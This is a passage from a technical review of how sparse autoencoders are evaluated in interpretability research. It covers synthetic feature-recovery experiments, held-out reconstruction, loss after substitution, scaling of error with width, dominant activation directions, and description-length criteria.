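- BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of activations, so one activation may get 15 and another 25.
- JumpReLU sets an entry to zero if it falls below a learned threshold.
- Matryoshka trains nested groups of latents, each of which has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it.

When all features fired equally often, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 and recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found only 3, while TopK found 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit on each code leaves training less room to settle on a different solution, but they did not test this.

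A dictionary of this size doesn't need the true features to reach an explained variance of 0.67. The data contain no noise, so the true directions with the right codes would explain all the variance, but even a random dictionary could explain more than two thirds. If we split 3,200 random directions into 20 groups of 160, and take from each group in turn the direction that best matches whatever is still unexplained, each choice removes about 6.8% of the remaining variance on average, so 20 choices remove about 75%. The SAE's encoder works in one pass and can't carry out this search, so training did achieve something.

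In a second experiment, the features' firing rates ranged from about one example in 16 to one in 316,000, which is closer to the long tail of rare latents seen in language models. Explained variance was about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three architectures recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. These percentages count every feature equally, but the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% account for about 99%. So part of the explained variance probably came from real features. The SAEs missed the rare ones, which contribute little to average error but may be the ones a researcher is looking for.

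The experiment is also close to the limit of what any method could solve. O'Neill and colleagues give the standard condition from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse codes from few measurements. When $K$ of $N$ features are active, the number of dimensions must exceed some multiple of $K \ln(N/K)$. Here $K \ln(N/K)$ is 20 ln(3,200/20), or about 101, and there are 100 dimensions. The condition doesn't specify the multiple, so the setup could be on either side of the limit.

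But the limit applies to working out the code of a single activation when the dictionary is already known. A dictionary can be learned from many activations, and TopK's success shows that, with equal firing rates, the data contained enough information to find nearly every direction. The other three architectures therefore failed in that setting because of problems in training.

The crowding may still have contributed to them. By the earlier estimate, $d/(2 \ln m)$, a simple encoder can handle only about 6 active latents in this setup. With 20 active, it would often activate the wrong latents even if the dictionary were correct. Training then adjusts the dictionary to fit those incorrect codes.

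Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting, with correlated features, would only be harder. Correlations plausibly do make the problem harder, but real activations may also be less crowded, which would make it easier. Their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model with 2,304-dimensional activations, had 73,728 latents and an L0 between 80 and 320. If the model had 73,728 features and 160 were active at once, $K \ln(N/K)$ would be about 980, less than half the number of dimensions. Nobody knows how many features the model has or how many are active at once, so it's unclear which setting is harder overall.

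An SAE can reconstruct its inputs almost perfectly and still recover few of the true features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 standard SAEs, with a ReLU and a penalty on code size, on 256 features in 64 dimensions. Up to about 8 features were active at once, and in most settings some formed nested pairs, like dogs and labradors. On 65,536 fresh examples, the squared error was at most about 0.1% of the average squared length. Yet across all the runs, only 215 of 51,200 possible matches reached the cosine cutoff of 0.95. Depending on the setting, the typical feature's best cosine was between 0.47 and 0.73, compared with about 0.34 for random directions, so training had turned the latents only part of the way toward the true features.

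The SAEs could fit the data so well because their codes were dense. On average, 75 to 123 latents were active in a space of only 64 dimensions, 10 to 28 times as many as in the true codes. Even a random dictionary of 256 directions could reconstruct any vector in that space exactly, using no more than 64 of them. A researcher who checked L0 alongside the error would have reason to distrust these SAEs, although Plascencia's count includes even minute activations.

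The penalties were also weak, since the largest would suppress only projections below 0.01, while the true features had strengths between 1 and 2. The experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its data almost perfectly while recovering almost none of the true features, but it doesn't show that a much stronger penalty would fail too.

Within the range he tested, Plascencia ruled out short training and large batches as explanations for the incomplete recovery. Doubling the training time in the setting with the best-aligned latents made almost no difference. None of the 3,300 further SAEs trained with the more usual small batches fully recovered the features, though a third of them had only 128 latents and could not have done so. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 latents did raise the share of matched features in one setting, from 0.1% to 3.6%.

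Plascencia also found no latent that met his criterion for merging a nested pair. Dorrell's analysis predicts such mixtures, but it assumes ideal codes. Plascencia does not determine whether the encoder, the number of features or the course of training explains the difference.

### A better fit from the wrong directions

In the experiments so far, the true dictionary could in principle have reconstructed the data at least as well as the trained SAE did. When L0 is too low, a wrong dictionary can reconstruct the data better than the true one. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, so there was no superposition. However, the features' firings were correlated, and 11 features were active on average.

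A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly, but with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. The researchers then built an SAE from the true feature directions, also with an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 new examples was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. Because the features are perpendicular, the SAE with the true directions measures every feature's strength correctly, so all of its error comes from the features it has to leave out.

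A smaller example shows why mixing features reduces the error. Suppose two perpendicular features have strength 1, the second is active 80% of the time when the first is active, and the code can use only one latent. A latent along the first feature leaves a squared error of 1 whenever both are active, for an average of 0.8 over the cases where the first is active. A latent halfway between the two directions corresponds to neither feature, but it reconstructs the pair exactly and leaves a squared error of 0.5 when the first feature occurs alone, for an average of 0.1.

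Training produces such mixtures even when the SAE starts at the correct dictionary. In a model with five features, of which two were active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the true dictionary and set its L0 to 1.8. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each acquired a component of it. When they made the correlation negative, the components became negative too. They also prove that when the SAE's L0 is below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error.

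Testing on held-out data can't reveal this problem, because the correlations are just as strong in new examples. Researchers often compare architectures by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and choosing the one with the lower curve. At any L0 below the true one, this method would lead them to reject the correct SAE.

An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, though less of it. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct. When L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE still learned the right features, but when L0 rose from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

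Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a check that doesn't require knowing the features. Mixed latents share components, so their directions overlap more than they should. In the synthetic data, the average absolute cosine between pairs of latents was lowest at the true L0. They then used a related measure to choose an L0 for Gemma-2-2B, and it coincided with the best results on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents predict a labelled property of the text. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. This conclusion depends on the model's features overlapping little, because a dictionary that correctly represented strongly overlapping features would also look mixed by this measure.

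### Whether a stronger encoder helps

O'Neill and colleagues found that stronger encoders recovered more of the ground truth. Their basic dataset had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly 3 active on each example. They compared a standard linear encoder, an encoder with a hidden layer, and sparse coding, which replaces the encoder with a search. They also ran the search with the dictionary of a trained SAE.

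They first tested encoding separately from dictionary learning. When they trained the encoders directly on the true codes, the correlation between output and true codes was about 0.1 higher for the widest multilayer encoder than for the linear one. When they supplied the true dictionary but not the codes, the multilayer encoders did nearly 10% better than the linear one, and the separate search did best. This is what one would expect from their theorem on the amortisation gap.

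In the third experiment, the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary from 1,024 training examples, with another 1,024 held out for testing. If an expressive encoder is going to overfit, it should do so here. The training set contains 8,192 numbers, and a multilayer encoder with 256 hidden units has 6,144 weights, while the linear encoder has only 128. Each method trained for 100,000 steps.

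The multilayer encoders still learned dictionaries about 10% closer to the true one than the standard SAE's, and their codes were slightly better. Sparse coding learned a dictionary as close to the true one as theirs, and its codes were over 10% better than every other method's. Any overfitting was therefore too small to cancel the benefit of better encoding. O'Neill and colleagues don't report the difference between training and test error, so the experiment doesn't measure statistical overfitting directly.

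Sparse coding also shows that an expressive encoder does not need many weights. Its search can compute more complicated codes than the linear encoder can, but it learns only the dictionary's 128 numbers from the training set, so it has fewer ways to memorise individual examples than the multilayer encoder.

The data also favoured strong encoders because every part of an activation came from one of the 16 features, so the problem that worried Bricken and colleagues couldn't arise. When O'Neill's team made some features more frequent and stronger than others, the recovery correlations for all the methods fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, and sparse coding's lead shrank.

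*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gave a different result on a larger and more complex test. It generates activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features active at a time. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a child feature can fire only if its parent does and siblings never fire together. Others are correlated, and firing rates vary widely. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because the researchers expect language models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

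One of the architectures Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained was the Matching Pursuit SAE. Its encoder selects the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. These SAEs reconstructed the activations unusually well without learning the true features. The researchers conclude that these SAEs exploit "superposition noise", and that more expressive encoders "can easily overfit".

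Statistical overfitting can't explain much of this, since each SAE trained on 200 million generated examples. A more likely explanation is that the dictionary has only enough latents for a quarter of the features. After the search subtracts the features it can represent, the remainder contains the missing features and the interference between them. In its later steps, the search selects whichever latents happen to match this remainder, much as the best of many random directions matches noise. Training then adjusts the dictionary to improve these matches.

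*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) separates the quality of the search from the quality of the dictionary. With the true dictionary, an iterative search recovered the codes almost perfectly at every scale tested. With an SAE's learned dictionary, the same search did no better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. O'Neill's team had seen a similar result in their third experiment, where a search on the learned dictionary gave about the same codes as the SAE.

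Improving the dictionary's learning rule as well as the search can produce better dictionaries. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, replaced the encoder with a search in which latents compete to explain the same part of an activation. They also changed the learning rule to compensate for the slow improvement of rare features' directions under ordinary gradient descent, where few examples update them. On data from SynthSAEBench, the method recovered the dictionary and detected rare features better than SAEs with trained encoders, and its advantage grew as features overlapped more. Chanin is also an author of this paper, so evidence both for and against expressive encoders has come from the same benchmark and partly from the same researchers.

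An expressive encoder is therefore not enough to cause overfitting. But it seems to make a poor dictionary harder to notice, because it can reconstruct the data well from almost any set of directions.

### From synthetic data to language models

A single synthetic counterexample can show that a metric is unreliable. If an SAE can explain two thirds of the variance while finding only 3 of 3,200 features, explained variance alone can't establish that an SAE has found a language model's features. Estimating how often the metric fails in practice would require synthetic data that resemble real activations in the ways that matter, and researchers don't know which ways matter.

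The results change considerably with the data and the training settings. TopK's recovery fell from 99.9% to 43% when only the firing rates changed. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents of the five architectures they tried, despite poor reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues tested four architectures on the same benchmark. Matryoshka came last, with an average best cosine of 0.31 at an L0 of 20, and TopK came first with 0.64. The two groups used different training settings and averaging methods, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK.

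Explained variance was a much better guide in that second set of runs. At an L0 of 20, it ranked the four architectures in the same order as recovery did. At an L0 of 100, the two rankings differed only in the order of BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which were nearly tied on both measures. Whether explained variance is useful or badly misleading can therefore depend on the synthetic setting.

The settings also differ in how crowded they are. The last two columns of this table show the compressed-sensing expression and the rough estimate for a simple encoder, both calculated with the number of true features.

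| Synthetic data | Features | Dimensions | Active at once | $K \ln(N/K)$ | Active features a simple encoder can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | 16 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 8 | 28 | 6 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 101 | 6 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 210 | 40 |

Only the data of Korznikov and colleagues are near the general limit. SynthSAEBench is well below it, and a simple encoder should just about work there, yet none of the SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained performed perfectly. Crowding therefore can't explain all the failures, though the narrow dictionary in SynthSAEBench is a separate source of difficulty.

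Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a one-way test: an architecture that fails on it is very unlikely to work on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail there. They reason that the synthetic data satisfy by construction the SAE assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions. They also point out that several patterns from language models reappear in their data, such as Matryoshka reconstructing poorly but scoring well on other tests. Their argument is reasonable as long as the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in some other way. TopK's near-perfect recovery in the simplest synthetic setting did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random versions of it remained competitive with the trained one.

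Known features also help test benchmarks, because researchers can build a perfect SAE as a reference point, which they can't do for a language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) takes 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench and adds deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one, which has 4,096 of the true directions and returns their exact strengths. A benchmark meant to measure feature recovery should rank the perfect SAE first and the damaged ones near the bottom.

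None of these generators includes a later layer that uses the activations, so a direction the SAE finds counts fully toward its score even if a real network would not use it.

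## What held-out reconstruction shows on real activations

Researchers can collect as many fresh activations as they like from a real language model and see what later layers do with them. The most common tests of an SAE therefore measure how well it reconstructs activations it did not train on, and how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstructions replace the activations.

### How to split the data

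The researcher should first set aside whole documents for testing, rather than individual tokens. A token's activation depends on all the text before it, so neighbouring tokens have related activations. If a researcher holds out a random tenth of the tokens from all documents, nearly every test activation will have closely related activations in the training set. A latent that has memorised one article's unusual topic will then help reconstruct that article's held-out activations, and the test won't detect the overfitting. Holding out whole documents prevents this, as long as no copy of a test document remains in the training set.

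Some overlap remains even then. In a left-to-right model, the activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so if every document starts with the same special token, that activation is identical in all of them.

The usual score is the squared error on the test activations divided by the squared error from always predicting the mean activation. This ratio is one minus the explained variance. SAEs should be compared at the same L0, since an SAE with more active latents will usually have a lower error even if its dictionary is no better.

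Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report unexplained variance on both training and test text. They trained SAEs on 5 million activations per model from Wikipedia articles, drawing each activation about 16 times on average, which gave the SAEs much more opportunity to memorise than the single pass used by Bricken and colleagues. With one dominant direction excluded because it needs separate treatment, the GPT-2 SAEs left 14.1% of the variance unexplained on the test text, and one of them left 14.1% on a sample of its training activations. The largest gap among nine models was in Qwen-2.5-7B, with 33.0% on test text and 31.6% on training activations. So statistical overfitting accounted for little of the average fit, even with repeated data.

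We can learn little about rare latents from a small gap of this kind, because they barely affect an average. The gap also applies only to the kind of text in the test. Suppose 2% of the test tokens are computer code, and an SAE leaves 50% of the variance unexplained on code and 20% on everything else. If both kinds of text have the same variance, the overall figure is 20.6%, which is too close to 20% to reveal the poor reconstruction on code. Delisle and Tan trained and tested on Wikipedia articles, so we can't tell from their close match how the same SAEs would do on code or conversation.

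SAEs also reconstruct early tokens more easily than later ones, so *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* leaves out the first 200 tokens of each passage. A test on short passages can therefore make an SAE look better than it would on long documents.

### Loss after substitution

Squared error penalizes errors of the same size equally, whatever their direction, but those errors may affect later layers differently. In the two-neuron example, the next layer depends only on the sum, so an error of (0.1, −0.1) doesn't affect it, while an error of (0.1, 0.1), which is the same size, changes the sum by 0.2.

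Researchers run the language model on held-out text, replace one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, and let the remaining layers continue. They then measure the rise in the model's loss, which is the average negative log probability it assigns to the correct next token. For a GPT-2 SAE, Delisle and Tan found that the loss rose from 3.96 to 4.04, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 8%.

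Many papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage of "loss recovered", where 0% is the loss after replacing the activations with zeros and 100% is the loss of the unmodified model. This percentage is often misleadingly high because using zeros raises the loss so much. If a model has a loss of 3 normally and 13 with zeros, an SAE that raises the loss to 3.2 scores 98%, although a rise of 0.2 is a serious drop in quality for a language model.

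*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more demanding comparison, based on how much computation it would take to train a language model from scratch to the same loss as the original model with the SAE's reconstructions in place. The largest SAE in the paper, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by the usual measure. But with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

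Random errors are also a poor baseline, apparently because a model is less sensitive to directions in which its activations rarely vary. *Decomposing the Dark Matter* describes an earlier finding that SAE errors raise the loss more than random errors of the same size, which seemed to suggest that SAEs were losing something especially important. The effect disappeared when later experiments replaced the random directions with differences between pairs of real activations.

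Loss after substitution is the first test here that depends on what later layers do. If a wider SAE lowers the squared error but leaves the loss unchanged, it is probably fitting more of something the model doesn't use. Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed, varied the width, and found that squared error and loss fell together along a smooth curve, so at least some of the additional fit was useful to the model.

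This doesn't show that the model uses the individual latents. Later layers receive only the reconstructed vector, so a perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged whatever dictionary produced it. A dictionary that brings this vector closer to the original will usually reduce the added loss, even if its directions mix several features.

### How error falls with width

Gao and colleagues first circulated their results in 2024, and they remain a useful reference for how reconstruction improves with size. They trained TopK SAEs on activations from five sixths of the way through GPT-4, first scaling each activation to length one. From SAEs of many widths and sparsity levels, they fitted a formula for the error at the end of training. With 32 active latents and a dictionary of $n$ latents, it comes to about

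$$0.20 + 1.49\, n^{-0.163}.$$

The formula gives an error of 0.51 for 16,384 latents and 0.42 for 131,072. The constant is the error that would remain no matter how wide the dictionary became. It falls slowly as the number of active latents increases, reaching about 0.18 at 128 active latents.

They also fitted the lowest error achievable with a given amount of computation as $0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$, where $C$ is the computation spent on the SAE as a fraction of that used to train GPT-4. Using ten times the computation reduces the part of the error above 0.09 by only 18%, and halving that part takes about 3,800 times the computation.

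A wider dictionary also tends to have less training data per latent. On GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed to reach the final error grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so a dictionary eight times wider needed about four times as many tokens, which left about half as many per latent. The SAE with 16 million latents trained on 40 billion tokens, or about 2,500 per latent, while the widest SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained had about 62,500 per latent. Gao and colleagues note that this trend must eventually break down, because otherwise each latent would have almost no data. The average error may keep falling smoothly even as the rarest latents become less reliable.

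A smooth fall in error can also come from latents that divide up a single feature. Some features seem to need more than one direction. *Decomposing the Dark Matter* cites earlier work that found circular representations in Mistral and Llama. Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle, and an SAE covers it with evenly spaced latents, using one at a time. With 8 latents, the average squared error is 5.0% of the feature vector's squared length. With 16 it is 1.3%, and each further doubling cuts the error to about a quarter.

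These gains also appear on fresh data, and the loss after substitution would also improve if the model uses the position on the circle. But the model still has only one feature there, and the additional latents are arbitrary points along it. Four latents, two for each axis, could reconstruct every position exactly if two could be active at once. A scaling curve alone can't show whether an SAE is finding new features or covering the same curved feature more finely.

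### The error that remains

*Decomposing the Dark Matter* examines the part of the error that width doesn't seem to remove. For SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-9B with about 60 active latents, the unexplained share of the variance followed approximately

$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}.$$

At a million latents this gives about 0.22, so most of the remaining error is the constant.

If that error were random, nothing in the activation would predict it. To check, the researchers fitted a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error on it. Across many SAEs, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors. A similar linear fit predicted 70–95% of the variation in the errors' squared size. SAEs of different sizes also reconstructed the same tokens poorly, and rescaling a small SAE's errors predicted much of the token-by-token variation in a larger SAE's errors.

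Adding the linear prediction to the SAE's reconstruction still left about 12.2% of the variance unexplained, and in this layer that share hardly changed as the SAE got wider. The researchers therefore divided the error into three parts. The first shrinks as the SAE learns more features. The second, about 6.4% of the variance, is linearly predictable but would remain even in an infinitely wide SAE if the trend continued. The third is nonlinear error, which makes up the unexplained 12.2%.

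The nonlinear error seems to contain fewer unlearned features than the linear part. New SAEs trained on it had worse reconstructions and less interpretable latents than SAEs trained on the linear part. But leaving either part out of the reconstruction raised the model's loss in proportion to the size of the missing part, so the nonlinear error also affects later layers and shouldn't be dismissed as noise.

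The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The regressions used about 247,000 activations from only 300 passages, with individual activations assigned at random to the training and test sets. Tokens from the same passage could therefore appear in both, which may have made the errors look more predictable than they would be on new documents. The constants also depend on extending a fitted curve far beyond the widest SAE, and a slightly different curve could flatten out at a different level.

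### Better codes from the same dictionary

Some of the remaining error comes from the encoder. A researcher can estimate how much by holding the trained dictionary fixed and searching for a better code for each activation, a method called inference-time optimisation.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried this on language models in 2024 with an algorithm called gradient pursuit. Like matching pursuit, it picks latents one at a time, but it also readjusts the strengths of those it has already picked. At the same L0, gradient pursuit preserved the model's predictions considerably better than the original encoders did. In one set of tests, the best dictionary came from an SAE trained with about 99 active latents, even when the search could use far fewer.

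The team also ran the search on a random dictionary of the same size, which performed very poorly. A strong search therefore can't make every dictionary look good at realistic levels of sparsity. The evidence for the codes themselves is weaker. For the latent the team plotted, the search and the encoder largely agreed when it was strongly active but hardly agreed when it was weakly active. The team read some examples and saw no obvious difference in interpretability, but did not compare them systematically.

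On the Gemma SAEs, *Decomposing the Dark Matter* reports that the same kind of search increased explained variance but reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so most of that error does not come from a poor choice of codes. Predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs earlier in the model reduced it more.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, by contrast, found in synthetic tests that a better search did not help with learned dictionaries. This is compatible with the results on language models because the synthetic tests measured whether the search recovered the true codes, while the language model tests measured reconstruction or loss.

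Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the shared encoder causes other problems besides reconstruction error. They tracked four during training: latents that never fire, latents that fire on a large share of inputs, feature absorption and feature splitting. Making the codes sparser generally made several of these worse. The problems eased considerably when they replaced some or all of the encoder's work with per-input optimisation. Because this takes a lot of compute, they also propose a less demanding compromise that groups latents by how much the activations that trigger them vary in direction.

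Their experiments are evidence that the encoder contributes to these problems, but it can't be the only cause. Dorrell showed that the usual loss favours absorption even with perfect codes, so a better search for codes may leave some absorption in place or even increase it.

### When one direction dominates the variance

Explained variance weights each direction by its share of the variance. In many language models, one direction has nearly all the variance because of massive activations, a few coordinates that take enormous values at certain tokens. Early layers produce these activations, which turn those tokens into attention sinks that attract a large share of the attention in later layers.

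Delisle and Tan studied how this affects SAEs in ten language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B. They mainly used TopK SAEs with 64 active latents and four times as many latents as activation dimensions. They first found each model's first principal component (PC1), the direction along which its activations vary most. In the middle layers, PC1 accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance.

If PC1's share of the variance is $w$, the overall unexplained share is

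$$w\,u_1 + (1-w)\,u_{\text{rest}},$$

where $u_1$ is the unexplained share along PC1 and $u_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained share in all other directions together. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.99888. The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so $u_1$ was close to zero, but $u_{\text{rest}}$ was 0.33. The overall figure is then about 0.00112 × 0.33, or 0.00037. An SAE can therefore report 99.96% explained variance while leaving a third of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

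This is a held-out result, measured on 200,000 test tokens. Fresh text doesn't reveal the problem because the same direction dominates there too. The score can even reverse a comparison between models, as these figures from Delisle and Tan show:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Reported explained variance | Unexplained outside PC1 | Unexplained outside PC1 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
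| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

The Qwen SAEs have the best reported score and the worst reconstruction outside PC1.

The dominant direction also distorts attempts to find the most important latents. Let $v$ be the direction of PC1 and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. An SAE can reconstruct the vector $a\,v$ with two latents that point along

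$$\cos\theta\; v + \sin\theta\; u \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\theta\; v - \sin\theta\; u,$$

each with strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$. The two perpendicular parts cancel. This works for every choice of $u$ and every angle below 90°, and a TopK SAE has no reason to prefer one solution to another, because it limits the number of active latents and ignores their strengths.

Removing one of these latents breaks the cancellation. If $\theta$ is 80°, removing one leaves a squared error of about $8.3a^2$, but removing both leaves only $a^2$. Removing a single latent can therefore greatly increase the error, even though the pair together reconstructs only one simple component.

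Delisle and Tan found this pattern in their SAEs, where the latents that seemed most important were less reproducible than randomly chosen ones. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, then checked whether the top 50 reappeared in SAEs trained from other random starting points. They counted a latent as reappearing if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other SAE. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match, compared with 19–27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

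Only 38 to 106 latents per model, about 1% of the active dictionary, were responsible, and these partly aligned with PC1. In four of the models, the researchers removed only the part of each top latent perpendicular to PC1. This left the reconstruction of PC1 intact but still produced 88–100% of the original damage, as the cancellation explanation predicts.

They tested the explanation further by adding a penalty on the latents' strengths to the TopK loss. Tilted latents need larger strengths to reconstruct PC1, so the penalty should favour latents that point along it. On GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. SAEs with the older design, which combines ReLU with a penalty, had shares of 95–100% in all eight models tested. The penalty makes the important latents reproducible, but it doesn't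 correct the explained variance, which still gives PC1 nearly all the weight.

Their main correction is to subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back to the reconstruction. The language model therefore still receives the signal it uses for attention sinks. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

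The corrected SAE reduced reconstruction error outside PC1 in every model where this was measured, usually by less than 5%. The exception was Qwen, where the error fell by 34% and the rise in loss after substitution fell by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065. At tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1. Qwen's SAE also used about 27 this way on ordinary tokens. The corrected SAE gets one extra number for the PC1 component, but when the researchers reduced it to 63 active latents to compensate, it kept 68–99% of the improvement in the four models they tested.

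Without changing an existing SAE, a researcher can exclude from its importance ranking any latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. With these latents excluded, 77.5–96% of the top 50 reappeared. To test whether the new rankings were more useful, Delisle and Tan edited five of the top 50 latents to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, this never worked on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With the new ranking, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. The improvement is modest, and on Gemma-2-2B the rate was about 65% with either ranking.

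The problem is more serious in some published SAEs than in others. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the unexplained share was only 2–5% higher outside PC1 than overall, so the constant that *Decomposing the Dark Matter* found in Gemma is probably not an artefact of PC1. In Qwen Scope, the unexplained share was typically about 99 times higher outside PC1 until the researchers removed the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths.

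Normalising the activations first can also change the result. For the same OpenAI dictionary, the error outside PC1 was 10.9 times the overall error on the original activations and 1.03 times on the normalised ones. Gao and colleagues also normalised their GPT-4 activations, which should limit the problem in their scaling laws, though they did not report the error outside PC1.

Delisle and Tan also tried whitening on Qwen, which rescales the activations so that their main directions have more nearly equal variance. This lowered the error outside PC1 by 39% but raised the overall error to 2.4 times its previous value. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much each direction should matter, and a direction's variance doesn't measure how much the network relies on it.

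### Charging for width

Even a score that weights directions sensibly tends to favour wider dictionaries. Gao and colleagues point out that comparing errors across widths is unfair, because a code drawn from more latents can carry more information.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting that information. They imagine sending each activation to someone else by sending its code, along with one copy of the dictionary. The best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits to achieve a given error. If each active latent's strength takes $B$ bits and there are $n$ latents to choose from, the code for one activation takes at most about

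$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 n)$$

bits. The dictionary adds very little per activation when the dataset is large. At 8 bits per number, the widest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues would add less than a tenth of a bit to each of its 8 billion training activations.

With 16,384 latents, identifying one takes 14 bits, so identifying 32 active latents takes 448 bits. With 131,072 latents, identifying one takes 17 bits, so identifying 32 takes 544. The eightfold wider dictionary therefore needs 96 more bits per activation to identify the active latents. If recording each latent's strength takes another 7 bits, the wider SAE has to reach the same error with 28 active latents instead of 32 to use no more bits in total.

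Counting the bits needed to specify directions removes the advantage that a wide dictionary gets from fitting noise. Suppose the sender must also send the remaining error, to a fixed precision. If the noise is spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, removing a small share $s$ of its variance saves about $ds/(2\ln 2)$ bits. The best of $n$ random directions removes a share of about $2\ln n/d$, as calculated earlier. The saving is therefore about $\log_2 n$ bits, which is the number needed to specify the direction. The sender must also send the strength, so fitting pure noise makes the message longer.

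By this standard, the additional latents in the wider GPT-4 SAEs seem justified. Gao and colleagues' formula gives an error of 0.47 for 16,384 latents with 64 active, and 0.42 for 131,072 latents with 32 active. At 7 bits per strength, the narrower SAE needs about 1,344 bits per activation and the wider one 768. The wider SAE has both a lower error and a shorter code, so it must capture some regularity in the activations.

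A dictionary can also be too wide. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate a description length of 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation directly would take 5,376 bits, although this comparison favors the SAE, which explains only 93% of the variance. For a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, they give a length of 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE's 1,405.

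A test of the description-length criterion on images of handwritten digits compared SAEs of different widths with the same test error. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments or dots, while very wide and sparse ones learned latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset. SAEs between these extremes gave the shortest description, and their latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

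The criterion can also limit feature splitting. Suppose two independent features are each active 10% of the time. Adding a separate latent for their combination lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, so a pure sparsity criterion would favour it, but it raises the description length from 0.94 to 0.95 bits. If each feature is instead active 90% of the time the other is, the extra latent lowers the description length to 0.60 bits and is worth adding.

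The rules for writing the message can change which dictionary is best. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that a code with a hierarchy, in which "bird" can be active only when "animal" is, would describe nested features in fewer bits than an ordinary SAE does. We can't tell from the activations which rules the network follows. Anthropic's team had also found that an information measure did not reliably track interpretability in its language model.

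A short description can also include things the network doesn't use. The regular disturbance that accompanies every French sentence is easy to compress, so a latent for it can shorten the description even if the next layer cancels the disturbance completely. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the permitted error to be measured as a rise in the model's loss instead of a squared distance. This version of the criterion would avoid the mistake, because a latent for an unused disturbance would add bits without lowering the loss. But it still depends only on the complete reconstruction, so it would favor a single latent for "the" in physics whenever that shortened the description, regardless of how the network represents the combination.

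## What reading the features shows
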